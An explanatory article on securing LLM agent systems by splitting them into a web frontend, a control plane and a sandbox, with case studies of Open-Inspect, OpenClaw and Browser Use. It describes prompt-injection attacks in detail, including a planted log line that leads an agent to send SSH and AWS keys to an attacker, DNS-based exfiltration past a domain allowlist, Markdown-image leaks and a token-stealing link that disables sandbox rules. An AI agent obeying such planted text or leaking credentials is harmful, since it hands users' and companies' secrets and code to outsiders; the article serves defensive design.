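# Trust zones in LLM agent systems: web frontend, control plane and sandbox

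## Why an agent system is split into three zones

A large language model (LLM) agent is a system in which a program, the harness, calls the model in a loop, carries out the actions specified in the model's text output, and feeds the results back until the task ends. Many agents can write and run code, which is useful well beyond programming. *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (Ubl and Arora, 2026) points out that a customer-support agent that writes a database query to look up an account works in the same way as a coding agent.

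An agent system needs secrets, such as API keys and passwords, which give access to anyone who holds them. The system uses them to call the company that hosts the model, and usually also to reach code repositories, databases or cloud accounts. Security engineers therefore divide the system into trust zones. Components in the same zone share the same access, and defenders assume that an attacker who takes over one of them has them all. A common division has three zones: a web frontend that people use, a control plane that holds the secrets, and a sandbox, which is an isolated container or virtual machine where the agent's code runs.

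### A log file that sends out keys

Ubl and Arora, writing for Vercel, a hosting company that sells sandboxes, give the example of an agent debugging a production failure. The harness, the developer's keys and any script the agent writes are all on one machine. The agent opens a log file. Most of its lines are ordinary records of a billing service timing out, but among them is a comment with a claim that the service has moved and a request to run a "diagnostic" that checks the connection.

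The diagnostic consists of two commands that send files to the same outside address. One sends `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, a private key used to log in to servers, and the other sends `~/.aws/credentials`, which holds the keys to an Amazon cloud account. The agent writes a script containing both commands and runs it, which gives the attacker the keys.

This is prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. It works because the model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the log as one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), lists the defences that researchers are trying, such as detectors and training that ranks instructions above data. All of them try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not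 have one.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) argues that if the only evidence of where a passage came from is the passage itself, an attacker can forge that evidence. Training can lower the success rate of attacks but can't guarantee that it reaches zero. The paper only sketches its proof, which shows that a working attack exists, not that one is easy to find. Even so, a builder who stores cloud keys next to the agent should probably worry. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC advises reducing the risk and impact of injection, and reconsidering the use of an LLM where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

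So it makes sense to look at the machine instead of the model. The theft needed four kinds of access:

- The agent could read text that a stranger had written. Servers routinely copy parts of incoming requests into their logs, so planting a line may not even require an account.
- The agent could run code that it had just written.
- The script ran under the developer's own user account, so the operating system let it open the key files.
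- The machine's egress, its outgoing network traffic, was open to any address.

A builder can do little about the first two, since an agent needs to read logs and run commands to debug. The other two, access to a private SSH key and a connection to a server unknown to the company, came only from sharing a machine. Debugging a billing timeout requires neither.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a design for agents that manage computer clusters. It draws on a rule of thumb popularised by the programmer Simon Willison. The rule is that serious harm usually requires three things in one session: untrusted input, access to sensitive data or privileged actions, and a way to communicate outward or change something. Removing any one of them limits what a successful prompt injection can do.

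The shared machine is still common. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor ship with sandboxes, but Ubl and Arora report that these are often off by default. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. The respondents came from Prasakis's professional network, a Zurich startup community and Georgia Tech forums. Prasakis treats the result as anecdotal, but it agrees with the Vercel account.

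### What each zone may hold

The three-zone design takes away the third kind of access and narrows the fourth. The table sets out the division in its strict form.

| Zone | What it may hold | What it may do | What it must never hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web frontend | The user's login state; the messages and results on screen | Start, watch and steer sessions by passing the user's requests to the control plane | Model-provider keys; OAuth tokens for outside services |
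| Control plane | Model-provider keys; OAuth tokens; the policy; the audit log | Create and stop sandboxes; check requests; call outside services for a session | Agent-written code that it would execute |
| Sandbox | The files for one task; one session token | Run whatever the agent writes; ask the control plane for everything else | Provider keys; OAuth tokens; the user's login cookie; other users' files |

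An OAuth token is a credential from a service such as GitHub that lets software act for a user with their consent. A session token is a short-lived credential that identifies one agent session to the control plane and has little use elsewhere. The audit log records requests and decisions, and it sits outside the sandbox so that the component being recorded cannot alter it.

Separating the frontend from the control plane limits the damage from a hijacked login. An attacker with one user's cookie can steer that user's sessions but cannot steal the company's model API key. The frontend should also hold few secrets because it displays text from the sandbox. If a page inserts that text as HTML without escaping it, a script planted in a log can run in the user's browser with the user's login.

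The table has no row for the harness because builders disagree about where to put it. Ubl and Arora would trust the harness like any other backend software, but not the model's choices or the code that results from them. They would therefore keep the harness outside the sandbox, as Anthropic does in its Managed Agents service. They argue that putting the harness and the generated code in one sandbox protects the rest of the company but lets the code steal any secrets the harness holds. A builder who prefers a shared sandbox can avoid this problem by keeping secrets out of the harness.

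In the divided system, the agent reads the same comment in the log file and may well write the same script. The script looks for an SSH key and cloud credentials but finds neither. If it tries to send something else to the outside address, the network rules block the connection. The injection has succeeded in that the agent did what the stranger asked, but the stranger receives nothing. The one remaining route out of the sandbox is through the control plane, which the agent can still ask to do things.

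### One request, from the browser and back

Three checks govern that route: authentication, authorisation and audit logging. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder whose terms are still in use, defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting that party access to something. It calls the party a principal, "the unit of accountability in a computer system". Audit logging records what each principal asked for and what the system decided, so that the principal can be held accountable.

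Suppose a developer uses a web page to ask an agent to find out why billing is failing and to open a GitHub pull request, a proposed code change for others to review.

1. The browser sends the message together with the user's login cookie, and the frontend checks the cookie. This authenticates a person.
2. The frontend passes the message to the control plane, which opens a session and records which user it belongs to and which repository it concerns. The control plane starts a sandbox, copies in the repository's files and issues a session token.
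3. The agent reads logs, edits files and runs tests. It needs no permission for any of this, because the work stays inside the sandbox.
4. The agent asks for a pull request. The request travels to the control plane with the session token, the name of the repository and the changed files. The control plane looks up the token and finds the session and the user behind it. This authenticates a session.
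5. The control plane compares the request with its policy. It checks that opening pull requests is among the allowed actions, that the repository is the one recorded in step 2, and that this user may write to it. This is the authorisation.
6. The control plane writes the request and its decision to the audit log. If the answer is yes, it adds the user's OAuth token and calls GitHub.
7. GitHub replies. The control plane logs the outcome and passes the reply to the sandbox without the token, and the frontend shows the developer a link.

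Without the authentication in step 4, the control plane has to accept whatever the sandbox reports about itself. Code in one user's sandbox could name another user's session and act on that user's repositories. The log would then attribute those actions to the wrong person, which is arguably worse than attributing them to nobody.

Without the authorisation in step 5, a valid session token would be enough to permit any request. An injected request comes from the genuine session and carries its genuine token, so it always passes authentication. The authorisation check also has to cover the details of the request. Podala Narasimha gives the example of a tool that changes how many copies of a program are running. An agent may need this tool daily, but calling it with zero shuts the program down. Blocking only the shutdown requires a rule about the argument, because a list of permitted tools would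 treat both calls the same way.

If someone later finds a strange pull request and there is no log, nobody can connect it to a user, a prompt or an approval. Podala Narasimha treats this as a separate threat and adds that a log also helps during an attack, because a burst of refused requests is a strong sign that an injection is in progress. A log inside the sandbox would serve neither purpose, since the code under suspicion could edit it.

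The reply in step 7 should be trusted no more than the log file, because a GitHub comment can also contain an injection. The injection would enter the agent's context along with the useful part of the answer.

### Rules from the age of shared computers

This reasoning predates language models. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Locks, guards and encrypted lines could keep outsiders away, but Anderson's panel was more worried about a malicious user with legitimate access, who could write and run any program. The owner of a sandbox that runs agent-written code is in much the same position.

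The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, run on every reference, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. The panel compared Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, with these requirements. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that protection switched off, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test exhaustively.

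In a three-zone system, the control plane acts as the reference monitor. Running it on a separate machine makes tampering harder, and closing every other route out of the sandbox ensures that requests go through it. The size requirement is harder to meet, because a control plane that handles logins, policy and connections to a dozen services is not small. Podala Narasimha concedes that the policy engine and the isolation software both add to what has to be trusted.

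Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles explain most of the table above. Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires, which is why the sandbox gets one token and no keys. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority, so it must be able to authenticate the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder also advised skepticism about reusing the result of an earlier check. Agent sessions can run for hours, and a developer may lose access to a repository partway through one. A control plane that checked access only at the start would keep opening pull requests after the developer had lost it.

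Bhattarai and Vu apply the reference monitor to agents almost unchanged. The model proposes an action from a fixed list. A checker that contains no language model uses fixed rules to decide whether to allow the action, and a separate trusted component carries it out. In their worked example, a PDF contains a hidden instruction to email an SSH key to the attacker. The agent drafts the email, but the checker blocks it because the contents are labeled "confidential" and nobody has cleared them for release. The log records the blocked action.

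The guarantee covers only actions that the policy forbids, and it holds only if the checker is correct and cannot be bypassed. A user who is allowed to send email can still send something harmful. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge this and distinguish authorisation security from overall safety. Neither they nor Podala Narasimha reports how often attacks succeed in practice, so the case for both designs rests on argument.

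The third old idea concerns a failure inside the trusted part. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

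Every check had passed. The compiler had both its own permission and the user's, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a trusted component that someone tricks into using its own authority for a person who lacks it. Tymshare tried letting the compiler switch explicitly between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities in the narrow sense used by operating-system researchers, which are unforgeable tickets that both name an object and grant access to it. With capabilities, the user could only have given the compiler a file that the user was allowed to write.

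A control plane can have the same problem. If it holds an OAuth token for fifty repositories and opens a pull request on whichever one the sandbox names, the sandbox in effect has access to all fifty. The remedy is to derive the authority from the session. Podala Narasimha proposes a token that identifies both the user and the agent, so that a service can allow only what both may do. Ubl and Arora achieve something similar by narrowing the tool, an approach very close to Hardy's ticket. A support agent working for one customer should receive a tool that reads that customer's records and takes no customer number, because an injection could change the number.

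The NCSC guidance calls the model itself an "inherently confusable deputy", so an agent system contains two deputies, the model and the control plane. Nobody knows how to stop the model from being confused, but the control plane is ordinary software, and its builders can make it check whose authority it is using.

### Stealing a secret and misusing it

The log-file attack does a different kind of damage from the Tymshare accident. The attacker gets a copy of the keys and can use them from any computer, without going through the agent system or its log, until someone notices and replaces them. The Tymshare user used the compiler's authority for a single write and took nothing away.

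*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows the second kind of damage with current software. The firm tested several unnamed web browsers with built-in agents, which automatically use the cookies of any site the user has logged into. The testers planted instructions in a document and asked the agent to summarise it. The agent instead opened a different site as the logged-in user, read a name off the page and tried to visit a web address containing that name.

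The address was an invented subdomain of wikipedia.org. The site did not need to exist, because looking up the address sent the name across the network, where an eavesdropper could read it if the lookup was unencrypted. The attack therefore got past a list of approved domains, and the attacker never held a password or a cookie.

Keeping secrets out of the sandbox prevents theft but does little to prevent misuse. The same is true of a credential broker, a proxy outside the sandbox that adds the real secret to approved outgoing requests (NVIDIA's agent workspace uses one). Ubl and Arora acknowledge that generated code behind such a proxy cannot copy a key but can make unintended calls for as long as the session runs. They still rank a separate sandbox combined with a broker as the strongest of the designs they compare.

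That seems right, because misuse is the lesser problem. It ends with the session, reaches only what the policy allows, and is recorded in the log. Narrow tools, argument checks and human approval for the riskiest actions reduce it further but do not eliminate it. Podala Narasimha notes that a permitted service restart may still be the wrong one, and that people who approve requests all day grow tired of reading them.

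Unlike secrets, the task's files have to be in the sandbox, and the system routinely sends parts of them to the model provider. A company that cannot let a file leave its control should therefore not put it in the sandbox.

### What the sandbox wall is made of

Everything so far assumes that code in the sandbox stays there. Whether it does depends largely on the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls files, memory and network connections. Programs request these resources from the kernel through system calls.

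A container shares the kernel of its host machine. The kernel limits which files and processes the program in the container can see, and can refuse some of its system calls, but one exploitable bug in a permitted call can be enough for the program to escape. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, found five agents that rely on Docker containers as their main safety mechanism, and no common isolation standard among agents that work interactively with a user.

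A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a supervising program called a hypervisor separates that kernel from the host. An attacker who breaks the virtual machine's kernel still has to break the hypervisor to reach the host. Brooker (2020), who co-wrote the paper on Amazon's Firecracker, describes the traditional choice as one between virtual machines, with strong security and high overhead, and containers, with weaker security and little overhead.

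Micro-VMs are designed to avoid the choice by leaving out most of the hardware that an ordinary virtual machine emulates. Firecracker gives its guest a network device, a disk and a keyboard with one button, which resets the guest. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, Firecracker starts in under 125 milliseconds on the company's test hardware, and having so few devices also leaves less to attack. Fast starts matter because a fresh sandbox for every session is practical only if users do not have to wait for it. Prasakis lists the commercial services E2B and Vercel Sandbox among those that use micro-VMs, while the sandboxes built into Claude Code and Codex rely on controls in the host's kernel.

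gVisor, an open-source project, takes a third approach. It is a program that imitates the Linux kernel, written from scratch in the language Go. When code in the sandbox asks for its process number, gVisor answers from its own table and the host kernel never receives the call. Some requests do require help from the host, and gVisor then makes a small set of calls itself, under tight restrictions. An attacker has to defeat both gVisor and the host kernel, which share no code. The price is slower system calls, and programs that need a kernel feature gVisor has not rebuilt will not run.

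It is fairly safe to rank containers as the weakest of the three, but less safe to rank micro-VMs above gVisor. gVisor's *Security Model* argues that a virtual machine's strength depends on how much host software supports it, and that virtualisation hardware alone does not guarantee strong isolation. All three are vulnerable to hardware side channels, in which one program infers another's data from the processor's behaviour.

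The type of sandbox also matters less than what the builder lets code inside it access. gVisor's developers warn that an attacker who takes over a program in the sandbox still gets everything the sandbox may reach. If the developer in the log-file example had copied the Amazon credentials into a micro-VM and left its outbound network access open, the script would have worked on the first try without escaping the VM.

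## Open-Inspect: a coding agent with a web client, a control plane and a sandbox

Open-Inspect is an open-source coding agent that companies host for their own staff. A user describes a task on a web page, in Slack or through a Chrome extension. The agent works on it in the cloud and proposes the result as a pull request. Its creator, Cole Murray, modelled it on Inspect, an in-house agent at the financial technology company Ramp.

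In *The Age of Async Agents*, a May 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast, Murray explained that clients had been using coding agents through Slack, where only the person who started a session could see it. A product manager who wanted an engineer's help had to copy the agent's reply and paste it somewhere else. Open-Inspect therefore lets several people watch and steer the same session, which makes it harder to control who can see what.

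The web client uses Next.js, a framework for building web applications. The control plane runs on two Cloudflare products: Workers, which are small programs run on demand, and Durable Objects, each of which pairs a program with its own private database. Every session gets one Durable Object. The sandboxes run on Modal, a cloud computing service. *How to build a company-internal background agent system* (Murray, 2026) names Daytona as a second supplier.

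Open-Inspect puts its harness, the open-source agent OpenCode, inside the sandbox. A small program called the bridge runs beside it and relays messages to the control plane. Murray told Latent Space that running the agent outside the sandbox is the better architecture but takes more work, because the builder has to manage the agent's state somewhere else. Vercel's Open Agents has the same three layers. Ubl and Arora of Vercel would keep the harness on the trusted side.

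### From login to pull request

A user signs in through GitHub, which issues an OAuth token to Open-Inspect. The control plane encrypts and stores the token. The user then chooses a repository, and the control plane creates a session without checking whether the user may see it.

The browser receives live updates on the agent's progress over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open and lets both sides send messages at any time. It first requests a WebSocket token, which is valid for one session, then includes the token in the message that subscribes it to that session.

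Open-Inspect starts preparing the sandbox as soon as the user begins to type. Modal restores the sandbox from a saved file system, which Open-Inspect rebuilds every 30 minutes with the latest code. The system clones the repository using a token from a GitHub App, an integration that an organisation installs on some or all of its repositories. The app acts under its own identity. Up to two scripts from the repository then run, one to install dependencies and one to start services such as a database.

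The user's prompt joins a queue, and OpenCode edits files and runs tests. Each commit carries the user's name and email address. The system pushes the finished branch with the GitHub App token, and the control plane opens the pull request with the user's OAuth token, which never enters the sandbox. If the user has no OAuth token, as may happen with users who come in through Slack, the control plane still pushes the branch and returns a link for opening the pull request by hand.

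| Step | Credential | What it gives access to |
|---|---|---|
| User signs in | GitHub login | The user's account in Open-Inspect |
| Browser joins a session | WebSocket token | One session |
| System clones and pushes code | GitHub App token | Every repository where the App is installed |
| Code in the sandbox uses other services | Repository secrets | Whatever each secret opens |
| Control plane opens the pull request | User's OAuth token | Repositories that the user can access |

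The token list in *Background Agents*, Open-Inspect's main README, omits the connections to the control plane from the web server and from the bridge. Each connection needs its own credential, because without one anyone who found the control plane's address could pose as a user or a sandbox.

The pull request is the only step that depends on the user's own GitHub permissions. GitHub will refuse it if the user cannot write to the repository, but by then the sandbox has read all the code and the system has pushed a branch, so the check comes too late to keep the code confidential.

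### What the control plane stores

Each session has its own small SQLite database. According to Open-Inspect's control-plane README, the database holds the session's repository and status, the participants with their encrypted GitHub tokens, the prompts, the agent's events (such as tool calls), and artifacts such as pull requests and screenshots. Another table matches each WebSocket connection to a participant. Cloudflare can unload an idle session from memory while its connections stay open, so the control plane needs this table to identify the sender of any later message.

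The control plane encrypts the GitHub tokens with AES-256-GCM, a standard method that uses a 256-bit key and detects changes to the encrypted data. This protects the tokens if someone copies the database without the key, but not if an attacker takes over the running control plane, which must be able to decrypt a token each time it opens a pull request.

A separate database holds repository secrets, such as a password for a test database, encrypted under a different key. An earlier copy of Open-Inspect's *Background Agents* shows no such database, so the project seems to have added it later. The documented interface lets a client list the names of these secrets and replace or delete the secrets, but has no request for reading a value. This keeps the values off the web page, but a user can still get them by starting a session on that repository and asking the agent to print them.

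These tables also serve as a partial audit log. The prompts are more reliable than the events because they reach the control plane from the user's side and code in the sandbox cannot rewrite them. The events come from the sandbox. If OpenCode runs a script, the control plane may record that the script started but not what it did, and a compromised sandbox could report events that never happened. Requests that the sandbox sends directly to GitHub with the App token bypass the control plane.

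The author's name on a commit is even weaker evidence, because Git accepts any name and email address in its configuration, and code in the sandbox can change that configuration.

### The secrets that enter the sandbox

The main drawback of this design, which Murray described to Latent Space, is that when the agent runs in the sandbox, its secrets have to be there too unless the builder arranges something else. In Open-Inspect, these include the GitHub App token and the repository's secrets. The control plane supplies them as environment variables, which any program in the session can normally read. OpenCode also has to reach a model provider, so the sandbox probably holds a credential for that too.

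The agent needs the repository secrets because it has to start an application to test it, and most applications need a few passwords to start. Murray said that many teams lack a good development setup, if they have one at all. He said that getting the secrets often means asking a colleague, so agents need them in a form that software can deliver.

The App token is the larger risk because it can clone and push to every repository where the company installed the App. If the agent debugging the billing service reads the planted log line from the earlier example, it finds no SSH key, but it does have this token. The project describes the token as ephemeral, which limits how long a thief can use it, but copying a few dozen repositories does not take long.

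The READMEs describe no limits on the sandbox's outgoing traffic. Even strict limits would have to allow traffic to `github.com` for this design to work, so an attacker could still steal code through GitHub. The planted text could include a token for the attacker's own repository and instructions to push the code there.

Open-Inspect can save a sandbox's files and restore them later to avoid a slow restart, but this adds a smaller problem. If the agent wrote a password into a configuration file, or an injection left a script behind, the saved copy contains it, and so does any sandbox restored from that copy.

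### Why every user gets the union of access

The developers warn that Open-Inspect is single-tenant only. A single-tenant system serves one customer, so it doesn't have to keep different customers' data separate. The condition in the README is stricter than the term suggests, because all users must be trusted members of the same organisation with access to the same repositories.

The reason is that all sessions in a deployment share a single GitHub App installation and use its permissions. Suppose Ana can read the billing repository on GitHub and Ben can read the payroll repository. An administrator installs the App on both repositories so that Ana and Ben can each use the agent. Ana can now start a session on payroll and ask the agent to explain the code, although GitHub would not show it to her.

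A session should reach only repositories where the App is installed and that its user may access on GitHub. Open-Inspect gives every user access to all repositories where the App is installed. Since the App must be installed on every repository that any user needs, each user can also reach whatever the others need. This makes the control plane a confused deputy, as Open-Inspect's developers document.

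Many companies with a single tenant probably fail the condition, because contractors often see only one project and few firms show their security team's repositories to everyone. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, told Latent Space that some customers had run into this problem when users with different permissions shared one GitHub App. Yan advises putting only narrowly scoped secrets on the machine, because a user can do anything there that the secrets allow.

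One argument for the looser rule is that checking users' GitHub permissions could shut out people the tool is meant to bring in. Murray recommends product managers and analysts as early users of such systems, and many of them may have no access to the code on GitHub. Instead of relying on GitHub permissions, a company could keep its own list of who may use the agent on which repository, but somebody would have to maintain it.

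To serve several tenants, according to Open-Inspect, the system would need three changes:

- Each tenant would have its own installation of the GitHub App, so that one customer's token could not open another's code.
- The control plane would check the user's access when it creates a session.
- The database would keep tenants apart, so that a search for sessions or secrets could not return another customer's.

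Those changes would still leave a gap in shared sessions. If Ben starts a legitimate session on payroll and Ana joins it, Ana can read the code in the agent's output and ask the agent for more. The control plane would have to check access when someone joins a session, as well as when it starts. It would also have to use the right person's OAuth token for each pull request, because the session's database may hold several.

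For the single-tenant version, the developers recommend putting the web client behind the company's single sign-on or private network and installing the App only on selected repositories. Limiting the repositories makes *I* smaller, but every user can still access all of it. GitHub also advises giving an App only the permissions it needs, which limits what a stolen token can do in each repository.

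### Narrower GitHub tokens

The shared token is a design choice, and other products avoid it. Ellipsis' *Permissions* describes a cloud agent that creates a new GitHub token for each session. The token lasts one hour and covers only the repositories in that sandbox, and the company can reduce it to read-only access. If Open-Inspect did the same, the injected log line could still make the agent copy the billing code, but the agent could not reach payroll. The token is not tied to a person, however, so Open-Inspect would need a separate check on whether Ana may start a session on payroll.

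Mistral's web-based coding agent leaves that decision to GitHub. According to Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions*, the agent clones, pushes and opens pull requests with a token that can do only what both the user's permissions and the App's allow. GitHub enforces this overlap, *I* ∩ *R(u)*, on every request. This restriction helps less when the user is a senior engineer with access to everything, since an injection in that person's session could reach nearly as much as the shared token can.

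elarkk's *Squire* describes a third design, a background agent partly inspired by Ramp's Inspect. Its sandbox never receives a GitHub credential that can change a repository. Trusted code outside the sandbox repeats the agent's repository changes, and network rules limit where the sandbox can connect. A compromised agent could still propose a bad change, but it could not push one by itself.

The strongest arrangement would probably combine these. The control plane would check the user's access, issue a read-only token for one repository, and push changes itself. Open-Inspect's control plane already handles pull requests this way, so doing the same for pushes looks feasible. Read access would remain a risk, because the agent needs to see the code it works on.

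### What the browser may hold

The browser only has to prove who the user is and which session they are watching, so it needs no GitHub tokens, provider keys or repository secrets. Its own credential is safer in a cookie that the server marks as HTTP-only, because scripts on the page cannot read it. Any script on the page, including one an attacker has planted, can read local storage, the other common place to keep a credential. With an HTTP-only cookie, a planted script can still send requests as the user while the page is open, but it cannot copy the login for use elsewhere.

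WebSockets complicate this. Cloudflare's guide to agent connections notes that a browser page cannot add its own headers when it opens a WebSocket, so it cannot attach a token in the usual way. If the page and the server share an origin (the same protocol, host name and port), the browser sends the login cookie automatically. Otherwise, Cloudflare recommends putting a short-lived signed token, valid for only one user or room, in the connection's address. It warns against putting a raw secret in the address, which tends to end up in server logs and browser histories.

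Open-Inspect sends its WebSocket token in the first message rather than in the URL. The server therefore has to accept the connection before it can authenticate the client, and it must ignore everything else until it has received and validated the token.

### Who may join a session

Anyone who joins an Open-Inspect session can send prompts, and the agent will run commands in response in a sandbox that holds the App token and the repository's secrets. For security purposes, permission to join is therefore close to permission to log in to the sandbox. The natural place to check whether a user may join is the request for a WebSocket token, when the web server can still identify the user.

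*Filter sessions by creator (ColeMurray, 2026)*, a change to Open-Inspect from May 2026, added a choice between "All" and "Mine" to the sidebar. This filter is not an access control, although it can look like one. In the first version, the browser looked up the user's ID and included it in the request for sessions. A reviewer asked Murray to move this step to the web server, mainly to simplify the code. The browser now sends only "mine", and the server identifies the user from the login and rejects any request that also specifies a creator.

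That change protects nothing here, since anyone can choose "All". But it puts the identity check where a later version with private sessions would need it, to stop a user from replacing their own ID with a colleague's.

A builder could also separate permission to watch a session from permission to control it. According to the documentation for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people usually run on their own computers, a browser with read access needs a new approval to get write or administrator access, and keeps its read access while it waits. In a shared coding session, the same rule would let a product manager follow the work without being able to run commands.

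The server should also check which website opened the connection. Browsers normally prevent a page on one site from reading another site's responses, but they let any page open a WebSocket to any server, and may attach the user's cookies. If the user is logged in, a hostile page they visit could use this to join a session as them. The browser sends the page's origin in a header that the page cannot change, so the server can refuse connections from unfamiliar origins.

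The READMEs for Open-Inspect mention no origin check. Its WebSocket token gives similar protection, because a hostile page could open the connection but would have no token to send. An origin check would still be a second barrier that is easy to add, but it cannot replace the token, since a non-browser client can set the Origin header to any value.

### Displaying what the agent produces

The frontend also has to display text from the sandbox safely. React, which Next.js is built on, escapes ordinary text by default, so a script planted in a log appears on the page as text and doesn't run. A script can still run if a developer renders agent output as HTML without sanitizing it first.

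An agent's output can leak data even if it contains no scripts. Agents usually write in Markdown, which can include images, and the browser fetches these automatically when it displays the text. An agent compromised by prompt injection could write an image URL that points to the attacker's server and ends with a stolen password. The sandbox's network rules would not block the request, because it comes from the user's computer. The frontend can prevent this by loading images only from its own server, usually with a content security policy, a list of permitted sources that the browser enforces. Links carry a similar risk, but the user has to click them.

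Open-Inspect's artifacts can include previews of the agent's work, and a preview of a web application contains code that the agent wrote. If the preview were served from the frontend's own origin, that code could act with the user's login. Previews should therefore be served from a separate domain that never receives the login cookie.

Filters cannot stop an agent compromised by prompt injection from deceiving the user with persuasive text. The agent can claim that the session has expired and ask for an API key, and the request will appear in an interface the user trusts. A frontend can make such requests less convincing by keeping agent output visually separate from its own messages and never asking for secrets in the chat.

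### The control page that gave away its token

OpenClaw had a frontend failure in early 2026. Users manage the assistant through a web page called the Control UI, which connects to a gateway, a server that acts as the control plane. The page stored a token for the gateway. *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), an entry in NVD, the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, reports that in versions before 2026.1.29 the page read the gateway's address from the link that opened it, then connected to that address and sent the token without asking the user.

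A link could make the page send its token to an attacker's server. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the attacker could then connect to the victim's gateway, change the sandbox and tool settings, and run commands on the victim's computer. Many users had set the gateway to accept connections only from the same machine, but this did not protect them because the victim's browser was on that machine and could make the connection.

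The token was valid, and the gateway was right to accept it. The mistake was in the page, which sent the token to whatever address the link specified. This was serious because an attacker with the token could use it to change the sandbox's rules, and so could turn off the restrictions without having to escape the sandbox.

SonicWall's *From Token Theft to Full System Takeover* rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10 and describes a two-stage fix. Version 2026.1.29 made the page ask for confirmation before switching to a new gateway. This stops the silent theft but depends on users reading the question. Later versions added an origin check to the gateway, which now rejects connections without a valid origin. The gateway accepts a connection if its origin matches the gateway's own host, if both are on the local machine, or if the owner has added the origin to an allowlist.

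Under the rule for the local machine, a page served by another program on the same computer would pass, even if that program is a web application the agent has just built. OpenClaw also requires a one-time approval for most new browsers, but it approves direct local connections automatically, so the token is the main remaining barrier for a local page.

Two further changes address the cause more directly. According to OpenClaw's *Control UI*, the page now keeps a token only for the current browser tab and the selected gateway address, so it does not need to send one gateway's token to another. OpenClaw Lab's *Control UI* adds that when a link sets the address, the user has to supply credentials because the page does not fall back on those in its configuration. The page also ignores an address set by a link when another site has embedded the page in a frame, where that site could trick a visitor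 into clicking something they cannot see.

Open-Inspect's WebSocket token directly grants much less access, since it opens a single session and none of the documented messages changes the sandbox's rules. But its holder can send prompts to that session's agent, which has the GitHub App token. Someone who stole the WebSocket token from the browser could ask the agent to clone the payroll repository and print the code on the page.

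## Browser Use: the whole agent runs in the sandbox

Browser Use sells agents that operate web browsers. A customer might ask one to collect prices from several shops and save them in a spreadsheet. Both Browser Use and Open-Inspect run the harness inside the sandbox, but Browser Use keeps its provider keys and cloud keys outside the sandbox.

### From a sandboxed tool to a sandboxed agent

Browser Use's first agents could only use a browser. They ran on AWS Lambda, which isolates each run of a program from the others. *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Sandbox Infrastructure* (Cundric, 2026), by an engineer at the company, describes what changed when it let agents write Python, run shell commands and create files. The harness ran on the company's backend and sent each piece of code to a separate sandbox over HTTP. That sandbox had nothing to leak, and Cundric considered the security fine.

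The harness shared a process with the company's public API, so every backend deployment killed all the running agents. An agent that used a lot of memory also slowed the API down for everyone.

In the second design, each agent runs entirely inside its own micro-VM and goes through a control plane for anything that requires a secret. Engineers can now redeploy the API without stopping agents, and an agent that runs out of memory crashes only its own VM. Browser Use first rented these VMs from Unikraft. According to Unikraft's *How Browser Use Built Their Agent Sandbox Infrastructure on Bare Metal* (2026), Browser Use had already tried Vercel Functions, Kubernetes, Docker and Daytona, and found them too slow to start, too weakly isolated or too expensive.

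Neither of Cundric's reasons for the move is about security. A separate trusted service for the harness, as in Anthropic's Managed Agents, would have solved both problems. In Browser Use's design, generated code shares a machine with the harness, so an attacker who takes over the sandbox can send any request the harness could. Security therefore depends on how the control plane limits those requests.

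### Three values and a lookup

The first version of the sandbox received three environment variables from outside: `SESSION_TOKEN`, `CONTROL_PLANE_URL` and `SESSION_ID`. Only the token is sensitive, and the sandbox includes it in every request. The control plane finds the token's session, checks that it is still active, and carries out the operation with the real credentials.

The control plane looks up each token, so ending a session can cancel its token immediately. Some systems instead use signed tokens, which a server accepts without a database lookup until they expire. These are faster to check, but a stolen one keeps working after the session ends.

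The lookup authenticates a session, but authorisation comes mostly from the short list of things the session can request, mainly model calls and access to its own files. That is enough for Browser Use, but a company whose agents work in customers' business systems needs finer rules. Context's *Agents with zero credentials* (2026) describes a similar design in which each task gets one key, which also determines the tools and data the agent may use. When the agent reads a customer database, Context's proxy adds the OAuth token of the user who started the task, so the database applies that user's permissions. This avoids the confused deputy problem in Open-Inspect, where everyone shares one GitHub App.

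Context compares its key to a valet ticket and claims that an attacker with full control of the sandbox can take only the actions the task already allowed. This is true if the proxy has no bugs, but the attacker can still misuse those actions.

In Cundric's design, the harness reaches the model through an interface with two versions. One calls the control plane. The other, an exception for local development and tests, calls the model directly, so it needs a provider key in the same process as the agent. A developer who uses the direct version should probably give it a separate key with a low spending limit.

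### Who keeps the conversation

A model keeps no state between calls, so a harness normally sends the whole conversation each time. In Browser Use's first micro-VM design, the sandbox sends only the new messages, such as the output of the last command. The control plane keeps the full history in its database, adds the new messages, sends everything to the model provider with the real key, and returns the reply. If a VM fails, another can continue the conversation from the same point.

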